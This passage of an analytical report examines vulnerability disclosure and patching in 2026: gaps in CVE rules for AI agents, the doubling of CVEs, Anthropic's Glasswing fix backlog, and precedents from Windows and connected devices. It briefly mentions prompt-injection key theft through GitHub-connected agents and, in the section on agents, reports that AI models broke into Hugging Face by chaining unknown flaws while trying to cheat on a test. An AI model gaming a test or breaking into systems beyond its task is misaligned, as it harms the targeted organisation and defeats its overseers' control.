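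Companies can also fix flaws in hosted services without telling anyone. The CVE rules recommend publishing a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if others need to act on it. Once a company has repaired its own servers, nobody else needs to act, and the company usually judges the potential harm itself. It could therefore leave a flaw like EchoLeak unpublished without clearly breaking the rules.

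Not disclosing a vulnerability is harder to defend when users have software to update. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal access keys through agents that work with GitHub's automation service. Anthropic paid him $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so people using older versions had no warning.

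A rule that took effect in August 2026 may make this less common. Companies that assign identifiers must now offer a way to request one without terms that restrict its publication, or they lose the right to decide first whether to assign one. If the rule works, CVE counts will rise because companies hide fewer flaws.

Some reports never become CVEs because the developer says the product is working as intended, as Anthropic did when OX Security objected to how MCP starts local servers. Others don't because the developer no longer maintains the software. The CVE Program recommends assigning identifiers to flaws in unsupported products, but a company can declare those products outside its scope, and the finder then has to persuade someone else to assign one.

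The rule against listing products that were never publicly available also excludes small programs that employees have coding agents write for their own teams. Kaspersky warns that the quality of AI-written code varies widely. If people increasingly have agents write software for a single use instead of installing a shared package, more flaws will be in programs that CVE counts can't cover. Each flaw would usually harm only one organisation, but nobody outside that organisation would be looking for it.

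Finally, deliberately malicious code isn't a vulnerability under the CVE rules, though a legitimate product that an attacker has tampered with may get a CVE. The malicious skills on ClawHub therefore wouldn't add to the count, although they were a more immediate danger to OpenClaw's users than most of its CVEs.

### The "disclosure vacuum"

In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published *The AI Agent Disclosure Vacuum*, which treats these omissions as a structural failure. As Münch (2026) summarises the case in *The Disclosure Vacuum Is a Remediation Vacuum in Disguise*, the CVE system is designed for flaws that have one responsible maker and a patch for a specific version. But an agent may combine a model from one company, a framework from another and MCP servers that nobody formally maintains, so each party can say the flaw belongs to someone else. *Position*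 (2024) had already argued that adapting existing reporting processes to AI was "doomed to fail", partly because no one had settled who owns a vulnerability.

Münch accepts much of this but thinks it misses the main problem. He notes that the paper's cases, including Flowise, EchoLeak, Langflow and MCP Inspector, had both CVEs and patches. Flowise's developers fixed a maximum-severity flaw in September 2025. Seven months later, when researchers confirmed that attackers were exploiting it, between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers on the internet were still running unpatched versions. Their owners had not acted on the existing CVE, so more CVEs wouldn't have helped them.

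The Flowise case is strong evidence that patching is a serious problem, but Münch's argument that patching matters more than disclosure is weaker. Flaws that nobody discloses are hard to use as case studies, so well-documented cases tend to be ones where disclosure worked. Münch himself mentions an exception, a report of SQL injection in an example MCP server that was ruled out of scope because the project was an archived demonstration, even though developers had copied it more than 5,000 times. He also co-founded Mondoo, which sells software for fixing vulnerabilities, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise fixing over disclosure.

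The Alliance has since gained the authority to assign CVE identifiers, but TechInformed reports that this initially covers only its own software tools. That won't do much about flaws in other people's agents.

### More flaws or more searching

The number of reported CVEs can depend heavily on how closely people look for flaws. In Trend Micro's own data, AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google had audited TensorFlow, its software for building AI models. Girnus and colleagues call that spike "artificial". TensorFlow hadn't become less secure, and the audit presumably made it safer.

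Girnus and colleagues argue that 2025 was different because the increase was spread across many products and didn't come from one company's audit. However, a general increase in searching for flaws could still explain it. In 2025 Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition, included AI infrastructure as a category for the first time. Girnus and colleagues expected this to lead to more findings in 2026, as usually happens when researchers turn to a new kind of product. Kaspersky also attributes much of the recent growth in all CVEs to AI tools that find flaws, but it concludes from the number of CVEs in AI products that their developers care more about features than security.

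At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE is a system for naming flaws, and that its growth partly reflects more organisations finding and reporting them. He suggested paying more attention to exploitation and to how quickly people fix flaws. Shifat and colleagues' data offer a little evidence on fixing. About four in five of the flaws they collected had a fix at the time and roughly 60 did not, but a single snapshot can't show whether the backlog was growing.

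A rise in AI-related CVEs from one year to the next shows that people found more flaws and that users had more patches to consider. It would be good evidence of worsening security only if researchers had searched about as hard, in about the same amount of code, in both years. Researchers could test whether security is getting worse by giving the same team the same amount of time with each year's new agents and comparing the results.

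Someone may publish a flaw years after a programmer introduced it. Shifat and colleagues cite an earlier study of 698 Python packages, which found that vulnerabilities often took more than three years to surface. Most software for building agents is younger than that. Many of the flaws written in 2024 and 2025 have probably not been found yet, so the count could keep rising for several years even if developers stopped adding new flaws today.

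## The doubling of all CVEs in 2026 and the backlog of fixes

CVE counts rose in 2026 for all kinds of software, not just AI products. By mid-November the year's total was already twice that for all of 2025, so AI-related CVEs would have to more than double in 2026 to grow faster than the rest. Flaws have become much easier to find, but fixing them still takes people's time, so fixes fall behind. Developers of agents are likely to face the same problem.

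### From a forecast of 59,427 to more than 100,000

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts the number of new CVEs each year. In February 2026, its central estimate for the year was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). FIRST also considered 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible" (SecureWorld, *FIRST Forecast*, 2026). In June, it raised its estimate to about 66,000 (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026).

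The real total passed that figure within about three months. CISA had counted more than 67,000 CVEs by late September, when experts were projecting 96,000 for the full year (Greig, 2026, *Google*). That projection was also too low. VulnCheck's count had reached 100,222 on 13 November, and the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

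The pace also increased during the year. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 CVEs from January to April, and Zero Day Clock, another tracking site, had 57,883 for the first eight months. Together with CVE.ICU's total, these figures imply the following rates:

| Period in 2026 | New CVEs | Per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to April | 20,293 | 169 |
| May to August | About 37,600 | About 306 |
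| 1 September to 13 November | About 39,800 | About 540 |

The three counts may follow slightly different rules, but that could hardly explain a tripling. If the autumn rate continued, the year would end with about 123,000 CVEs, more than the top of FIRST's range. The rate may well fall in December, though. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) points out that a dip in the count often just means people are on holiday.

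### More cataloguing in spring, more searching in summer

The early increase came largely from cataloguing. Gamblin found that GitHub published 785 CVEs from January to April 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026, while VulnCheck went from 26 to 837. GitHub had enlarged its team and was giving CVE identifiers to old advisories that lacked them. VulnCheck was assigning identifiers to flaws that no other CNA had claimed. Many of these flaws were already public, so listing them didn't make anyone less safe.

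According to Gamblin's figures, GitHub and VulnCheck together published 4,339 more CVEs than a year earlier. That is about two-thirds of the 6,420 by which the total exceeded the February forecast, although he writes that the two organisations explain almost all of the excess.

The size of that excess is doubtful too. Gamblin found that the total was running 46% above forecast because his baseline added up to 43,757 CVEs for the year, far below the median of 59,427 that FIRST had published. Spreading the published median over the months in the same proportions gives about 18,800 CVEs by the end of April, and the actual number was only about 8% higher. The growth in GitHub's and VulnCheck's numbers is real whichever baseline is right.

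Gamblin estimated that AI-found flaws made up less than 1% of the total in those four months. This is probably too low, because researchers who find a flaw with an AI tool don't have to say so. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck was saying that AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing", according to Cornelißen. Nobody seems to have counted these flaws properly, so his statement is an informed impression. If he is right, most AI-found flaws come from a large number of researchers and companies, since VulnCheck could credit only 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

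The best evidence that people were really finding more flaws comes from the research group Epoch AI, which counted only high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Oracle and Mozilla. These organisations published around 1,550 such CVEs in June, more than three times the monthly record from before April, and around 2,500 in July, about five times that record. GitHub's cataloguing of other people's old advisories can't explain the rise, because Epoch AI counted GitHub's CVEs only for GitHub's own products.

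The timing is consistent with AI causing some of the rise. Anthropic announced in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws on its own. Researchers usually give developers up to 90 days before they publish a flaw, so many of those found in April would have become public by early July. But Epoch AI warns that part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for bugs, regardless of the tools used. Severity ratings also change after publication. Epoch AI first put the June figure at more than 3.5 times the record, then lowered that multiple after revised ratings raised the record from about 440 to about 490.

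None of this shows that Microsoft or Apple wrote worse software in 2026, since many of the flaws were old. In the clearest case, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, many of them in long-standing code. Mozilla published only 176 CVEs in the first four months of the year, so it must have grouped many of the 271 under shared CVEs or left them out. A CVE count can therefore understate how many flaws a search found, and it can also make software look less secure than it is.

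### Whether attackers are exploiting more flaws

For users, the number of flaws that attackers exploit matters more than the number in the CVE list. FIRST concluded in June that the number of exploited flaws was flat. According to Help Net Security, FIRST advises people who maintain code to expect roughly twice the work, and those who patch running systems to expect a steady load.

Gamblin's calculation supports the same conclusion. He called a flaw "actionable" if it was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities or had an EPSS score above 10%. He expected GitHub to publish 7,773 CVEs from May to December, of which only 47 would be actionable. He expected VulnCheck to publish 3,027, of which 22 would be actionable.

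Google's figures, published at the end of September, are less reassuring. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Greig reports that Google found 141 vulnerabilities that were disclosed and exploited from January to August, after 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 212, two-thirds more than in 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives the rise as almost 100%, which would make sense if Google compared the same eight months of each year.

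The disagreement comes partly from the periods the data cover. Gamblin's data, which FIRST also cited in June, ended in April, before most of the year's CVEs had appeared, while Google's ran to the end of August. Gamblin also forecast which flaws would need quick action, and only for two organisations that mostly list flaws in open-source packages, whereas Google counted flaws that attackers had already exploited, in any product.

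The reassuring view also partly confuses a share with a number. Help Net Security reports that the share of CVEs needing fast action held steady. But if the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number doubles as well. Three catalogues all show an increase:

| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Flaws disclosed and exploited in the period | 127 | 141 by the end of August |
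| CISA | Entries added to its catalogue | 245 | 290 to 300 expected |
| VulnCheck | Exploited flaws in its catalogue | About 670 | 1,363 by mid-November |

The CISA figures come from Trend Micro (2026). VulnCheck's 2026 number comes from Cornelißen, and its 2025 number is an estimate based on VulnCheck's statement that the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4%. Part of VulnCheck's increase may come from its new decoy servers, and CISA's much smaller rise may partly reflect how slowly it adds entries. The number of exploited flaws probably grew in 2026, but whether it grew by a fifth or doubled is unclear.

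Attackers also seem to have become faster. Cornelißen reports VulnCheck's finding that the median time from a CVE's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Part of this drop may come from the growth in new CVEs, because when more flaws are new, more of the exploited ones will be too. But Google saw the same pattern in individual attacks. It attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers turning published flaws into working attacks, and less to attacks on undisclosed flaws. Google thinks attackers may be using language models to compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed.

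For example, an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and BeyondTrust fixed it. But within four days of disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw, and within a week five more groups were doing so. Finding the flaw helped customers who patched quickly but harmed those who didn't, at least for a while.

### How NIST, CISA and curl changed their procedures

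The organisations that process vulnerability reports have mostly responded by doing less work on each report. NIST had already decided in April to concentrate on the most important records in the National Vulnerability Database. It moved about 29,000 waiting CVEs to a category called "Not Scheduled", according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Trend Micro reports that NIST had fully analysed only about 28% of the CVEs from 2025, so the problem was serious before the surge.

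In June, CISA replaced the flat 14-day deadline for US federal agencies to fix flaws in its catalogue. The deadline now depends on whether the affected system can be reached from the internet, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the most serious cases, agencies have three days. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, and it suits much of the software for building agents. For example, a Langflow server with no login check would be a high priority. The criteria fit a flaw like EchoLeak less well, because the attacker steals data through an assistant without taking over a machine.

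The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, went further. Since 26 October it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Cornelißen notes that more than 90% of the reports curl received in recent years were below high severity. Attackers can read public reports too, but curl's maintainers evidently consider that a smaller problem than handling every report in private.

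### The backlog from Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides the most detailed public data on how fast developers fix flaws found by AI. Anthropic launched it on 7 April to find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. The project gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced places for about 150 more. Most partners fix their own products privately, so outsiders can't measure their progress. But Anthropic also searches open-source projects and publishes a running tally of the results.

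The process has several steps, and at most of them a person has to do something. The model first produces a list of possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges how severe it is and writes a report for the people who maintain the software. Some maintainers ask to receive the model's findings without this check. They then have to decide whether the report is correct, write a patch, test it and release it. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had recorded these numbers:

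| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly to maintainers | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first delay comes before maintainers are told about a flaw. The outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had reported to maintainers after review. Some of those will be duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

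The backlog in the usual sense begins when a report reaches the maintainer. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved the tally for 22 May, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the figures for early September:

| Date | Reported | Patched | Share patched | Not patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
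| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| Early September 2026 | About 2,550 | 421 | About 17% | About 2,130 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

Between May and November, the patched share doubled while the number of unpatched flaws tripled. The backlog therefore shrank as a share of all the flaws but grew in number, much like the untested systems in the invented example at the start. The 4,458 unpatched flaws matter more to an attacker than the 12% patched share.

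The September row is less certain than the others, because its two main figures come from separate lists that Garrity found didn't match. But if it is roughly right, the share was falling again by November. Maintainers were patching almost four flaws a day, up from three over the summer, but Anthropic's reports had risen from about nine a day to about 46. At the autumn rate of patching, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing new.

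Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave several explanations for the low number of patches in May: most reports were still within the 90 days maintainers get before publication, Anthropic had probably missed some patches released without an advisory, and the projects were overloaded. The 90 days have since passed for all 1,596 findings reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those findings, 967 of them would still have had no known patch in November, and the deadline can't explain that. But the deadline probably still applied to more than half of the 4,458 unpatched findings, because Anthropic had sent about half of all its reports since early September.

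### How many of the unpatched findings are serious

An unpatched report may not describe a dangerous flaw. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about 17% of the total (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The 94.2% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code.

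The curl maintainers had a worse experience with Anthropic's scanner. Of its 34 published reports, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Researchers have examined curl unusually closely for years, so it may have had few serious flaws left to find. But Claude also overstated severity elsewhere. Among findings that had both ratings in September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

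VulnCheck, by contrast, understates the number of fixes when it writes that Anthropic recorded just 15 more in two months. It counted only findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which rose from 202 to 217. Anthropic's own total, which also includes patches that maintainers released without replying to the report, rose by 208. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, which may explain its sharp tone.

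Outsiders can't tell how dangerous the backlog is, because Anthropic withholds the details of most findings until the disclosure period ends. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to having to trust the company. Withholding the details of an unpatched flaw is reasonable, since publishing them would help attackers. But until the details are published, the 4,458 could include thousands of serious flaws or only several hundred.

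### Is human capacity a structural limit?

One argument for a structural limit is that finding flaws is easier to scale up than fixing them. A company can find twice as many flaws by running its model on twice as many computers, but each fix needs someone who understands the program well enough to change it without breaking something else, and few people know a given open-source project that well. Anthropic reported in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

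Better models could lengthen the backlog of fixes before they shorten it. Each new model finds flaws that earlier ones missed, while the number of maintainers stays about the same. The longer a finding waits for a fix, the more likely it is that someone else, possibly an attacker, will discover the same flaw. VulnCheck's figures give some support for this. The number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November, but the ledger is updated in bulk, so many of these may be older.

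Average repair times can understate the problem. Anthropic wrote in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported, so an average based only on finished patches would have left out most of the slow cases.

Firefox is the strongest counterexample to the capacity argument. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws for one release, more than the maintainers of several hundred open-source projects together patched in the two months to November. Its paid engineers knew the code and had built their own system for running the model and checking its results. Mozilla also didn't have to persuade anyone else to accept a patch.

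Companies that repair their own code have made similar progress. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security, a product that finds flaws and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, over 25 times the autumn rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). "Issues" could include minor problems with settings, but the number shows how much a company can fix with enough staff and computing power.

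These cases suggest that the main bottleneck is a shortage of volunteer labour, which money and better tools could ease. AI can write a patch for a volunteer as well as for a company, but the volunteer still has to review it, and a careless patch can leave the flaw in place, as happened with Langflow.

Proofs could reduce the need for review. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such a proof establishes that a program can't fail in a specified way, so nobody has to search for that failure again. Producing these proofs, a process known as formal verification, used to take a lot of labor. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

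The proofs also have limits. One shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, and it wouldn't detect a missing password check. Someone has to decide which properties are worth proving. Even so, 123 libraries in one project is strong evidence that part of the work people thought only experts could do is becoming easy.

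Neither patches nor proofs help a user who doesn't install the updated software. Anthropic acknowledges that its count of patched flaws doesn't show how many people have updated. Attackers now often start from a published patch. This part of the delay will be harder for AI to remove, because an organisation may reasonably want to test an update that could shut down a hospital or a factory.

More money, experience and AI assistance would therefore reduce the capacity limit, but it could still last for years in volunteer projects, since the companies that depend on their software have often been unwilling to pay for its upkeep. Anthropic has begun to support an effort by the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers process reports. Anthropic also plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. That will put pressure on maintainers to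 act sooner, but if they can't, more flaws will become public without a patch.

There is a good reason for the shorter period, though. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack. If he is right, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to, and maintainers will have to release fixes faster in any case.

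### What follows for AI agents

Nearly all of these vulnerabilities are in ordinary software. The CVEs that Anthropic lists are in programs such as the office suite LibreOffice, the Linux kernel and the encryption library wolfSSL. Most are memory errors, and none is in an AI agent. Therefore, neither the doubling of all CVEs nor the Glasswing backlog is evidence that agents have become less secure.

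Agents do depend on this software, however. Two of the listed flaws were in runc and Firecracker, which isolate software from the rest of a computer. Developers can use them to contain an agent that has followed an injected instruction. The runc flaw let a malicious package write to files outside its isolated environment. Developers who used runc would have had to install the update even if they had secured their agents in every other way.

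Agents can also exploit software flaws. Epoch AI describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working with a stronger unreleased model, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The models combined at least three previously unknown flaws. A large backlog of unpatched flaws makes such a break-in easier, even if the agent's own code is secure.

People will increasingly use the same search tools on agents, and the results will probably depend on who maintains each agent. A large company can repair its own agent as Mozilla repaired Firefox. OpenClaw's maintainers also fixed most of the flaws in their advisories, but the project had hundreds of contributors. Individuals built about three-quarters of the MCP servers in one survey, and many of these developers have probably moved on to other projects. If a model found flaws in thousands of those servers at once, there might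 be nobody to read the reports.

NIST may also take longer to analyze vulnerabilities in agent software. A new tool for connecting agents to email will often fall outside NIST's priorities, so its CVE may go without a severity score or a list of affected versions. A company that relies on that data to decide what to patch could easily miss the vulnerability.

Faster patching would help with the ordinary flaws that make up most agent-related CVEs, but it would help much less with prompt injection, which has no complete fix.

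## Two precedents: Windows after 2002 and consumer connected devices

More money and better tools could clear much of the backlog of fixes, but someone has to be willing to pay. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that software companies often have good commercial reasons not to pay. If he was right, a gap between deployment and security can last even when engineers know how to close it. Windows and cheap internet-connected devices both tested his argument, with quite different results.

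### Why insecure products can win

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson argues that software markets reward arriving early more than arriving with a secure product. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, the first copy costs far more to make than later ones, and customers find it expensive to switch, so one company tends to become dominant. Anderson sums up the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational. Strict security can even make a company lose its lead, because it makes work harder for the outside programmers whose applications attract users.

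Customers usually can't tell which products are safer, so they can't reward the companies that make them. Anderson uses an example from the economist George Akerlof, a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Independent evaluations help less when the seller pays for them, because the seller can shop around for the evaluator who asks the fewest questions.

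The losses may also fall on somebody else. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who pointed out that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer but hardly $1 to stop attackers using it against Amazon. Cash machines provide some evidence that it matters who bears the loss. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's claim of fraud had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

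Parts of this argument apply to agents. Orca Security found companies skipping basic controls "for speed", and the AI Agent Index found no public information about outside testing for 23 of 30 agents, so customers can't easily compare them. There is less evidence about who bears the losses when an agent goes wrong.

### How Microsoft changed Windows

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red, a program that spreads between computers by itself, infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, according to the internet research group CAIDA (2001). Code Red and a second worm, Nimda, attacked Microsoft's web server. In September the consultancy Gartner told companies hit by both worms to look at alternatives immediately (The Register, 2001). Microsoft's customers suffered the damage themselves, and they could switch to products such as Apache.

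Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo on 15 January 2002, telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. He gave a commercial reason, writing that great features "won't matter unless customers trust our software". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the full text and faulted Gates for praising a change to the email program Outlook that, in the writer's view, Microsoft had made only after years of public humiliation.

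But the company did act on the memo. Microsoft (2003) reports that more than 11,000 Windows engineers stopped development for 10 weeks to take security training and search the code for flaws. They found half of the bugs through threat modelling, in which a team works out how an attacker could misuse a design. Microsoft also disabled or restricted more than 20 services by default in its next server system, including the web server, which many customers might not have realised they were running.

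Another worm, Blaster, spread in August 2003 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before, so it infected computers whose owners hadn't updated. In response, Microsoft decided to switch on the Windows XP firewall by default (Bekker, 2003). A year later it finished Service Pack 2, a free update with safer default settings and protection against a common type of memory error. Microsoft expected to deliver it to about 100 million PCs in two months through automatic updates (Microsoft, 2004). Even with its chairman's support and enormous resources, the company took three years to get from Code Red to Service Pack 2.

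Anderson had suggested that one way to make such progress was to find a single change, such as a new compiler, that removes many bugs at once. (A compiler turns a programmer's code into a program the computer can run.) Microsoft's compiler did gain settings that blocked whole classes of attack, so programmers could protect their software without finding each mistake.

To show that security had improved, Microsoft compared the number of security bulletins it had issued:

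| Product | Period | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows server (2000 and 2003 versions) | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

These figures have some of the same problems as CVE counts, and one bulletin can cover several flaws. The Windows row includes only bulletins rated critical or important. Microsoft had to re-rate the older ones because its scale had changed, as it explained in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004). Still, all three falls are large. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Microsoft's account of how it made its new methods mandatory, called the results encouraging but said it was too early for firm conclusions.

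Infections are a better measure because they show what happened to users. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) reports data from a Microsoft tool that removed malicious software from 5.7 million PCs. Most PCs running the tool had Service Pack 2, and these made up 89% of the machines cleaned. After Microsoft adjusted for how often the tool ran on each version of Windows, Service Pack 2 accounted for only 3% of removals, while the two earlier editions of Windows XP together accounted for 63%. On average, each of those two editions therefore had roughly ten times the infection rate of Service Pack 2.

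Matt Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's report, gave Service Pack 2 only part of the credit, because people who had installed it were also more likely to use automatic updates and probably took fewer risks online.

Microsoft also got better at handling emergencies. Recovery took 38 days after Blaster but five after the Sasser worm of April 2004, according to Microsoft's *Sasser Worm Anniversary & MSRC Learnings* (2005). Sasser struck before Service Pack 2 came out, so the faster recovery owed more to better planning than to safer software. No other big network worm struck in the following year. A Microsoft manager credited the firewall, automatic updates and greater awareness, according to eWeek's *Sasser*.

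Users benefited more slowly than the figures for new products suggest. MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that software written before the memo would make up most Windows installations for several more years.

The change in priorities didn't last either. In April 2024 a US government review board blamed "a cascade of errors" at Microsoft for letting Chinese state-backed hackers into senior officials' email, Fortune (2024) reported. The board concluded that the company had "drifted away" from the spirit of the 2002 memo, according to GeekWire. By then Microsoft was also running cloud services for its customers, so it had far more to protect.

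### Whether software gets safer with age

Microsoft's figures compare one version with the next, so they don't show whether a program becomes safer simply because people keep finding and fixing its flaws.

Anderson doubted that this would be enough to stop an attacker. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug is almost certainly still there. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which don't follow from his assumptions. The correct figures make his point stronger.)

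AI tools let both sides test much more, and under the same assumptions this has an odd effect:

| Testing by both sides | Bugs the attacker finds | Share the defender finds | Attacker's bugs the defender missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderson's example | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Almost none |

The attacker's position improves at first and then collapses, because the defender runs out of bugs to find. But in real programs, some bugs are much harder to find than others, defenders can't fix everything they find, and programmers keep adding new bugs.

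Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) later studied what happens to old flaws in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritised security. If even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either.

The study covered 15 versions over seven and a half years, starting in May 1998, and traced each of 140 reported flaws back through the old code to find when it first appeared. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. At least 61% of the code in the last version had also been there, unchanged, since the first, so the high share of old flaws doesn't show that the early code was worse.

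Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a drop too large to put down to chance. But progress was slow. Half of the original flaws reported had survived at least 2.6 years. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

The study's main difficulty was that nobody records how many hours people spend looking for flaws. If researchers had lost interest in the older code, reports would have fallen without OpenBSD becoming any safer. On the other hand, the study did not count changes that made the remaining flaws less harmful.

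In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became safer with time, but newer code wasn't necessarily more secure than older code. A program can improve and still have many flaws left, as Mozilla's 2026 search of Firefox showed.

So age helps mainly where developers leave the code unchanged. OpenClaw's code changed too quickly in its first months to benefit much, and replacing an agent's model can change the agent's behaviour even if its code stays the same.

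### Eight years of default passwords

In the autumn of 2016, attackers used a program called Mirai to take over hundreds of thousands of home routers, cameras and video recorders. Mirai logged in to them by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. On 21 October the attackers used these devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, and many people couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for hours.

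Unlike prompt injection, this problem had a simple and complete fix, which was to give every device its own password. Manufacturers had little reason to adopt it, because an infected camera usually kept working and its owner noticed nothing, while the losses fell on Dyn and its customers. This was almost exactly the situation Varian had described. Many companies also made the devices, so there was no equivalent of Microsoft, and owners often had no easy way to update them.

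The UK government tried a voluntary code in 2018, and its first rule was against default passwords. A binding law, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, took effect on 29 April 2024, seven and a half years after the attack on Dyn. It bans universal default passwords and requires manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates, though they can choose a short period. The rules apply to new devices, so they don't cover cameras already installed, or software agents sold on their own.

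The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, and it does cover software. As adopted in 2024, it has two main starting dates:

- From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. This includes products already on the market.
- From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. Manufacturers must then fix flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

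A coding agent that a company sells for installation on customers' computers should fall under the Act, and so should the company's own online service if the agent can't work without it. An agent that people use only through a website will mostly fall outside the Act, although other EU rules cover some cloud services. The Act exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, which would probably include many MCP servers written by individuals. It places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects.

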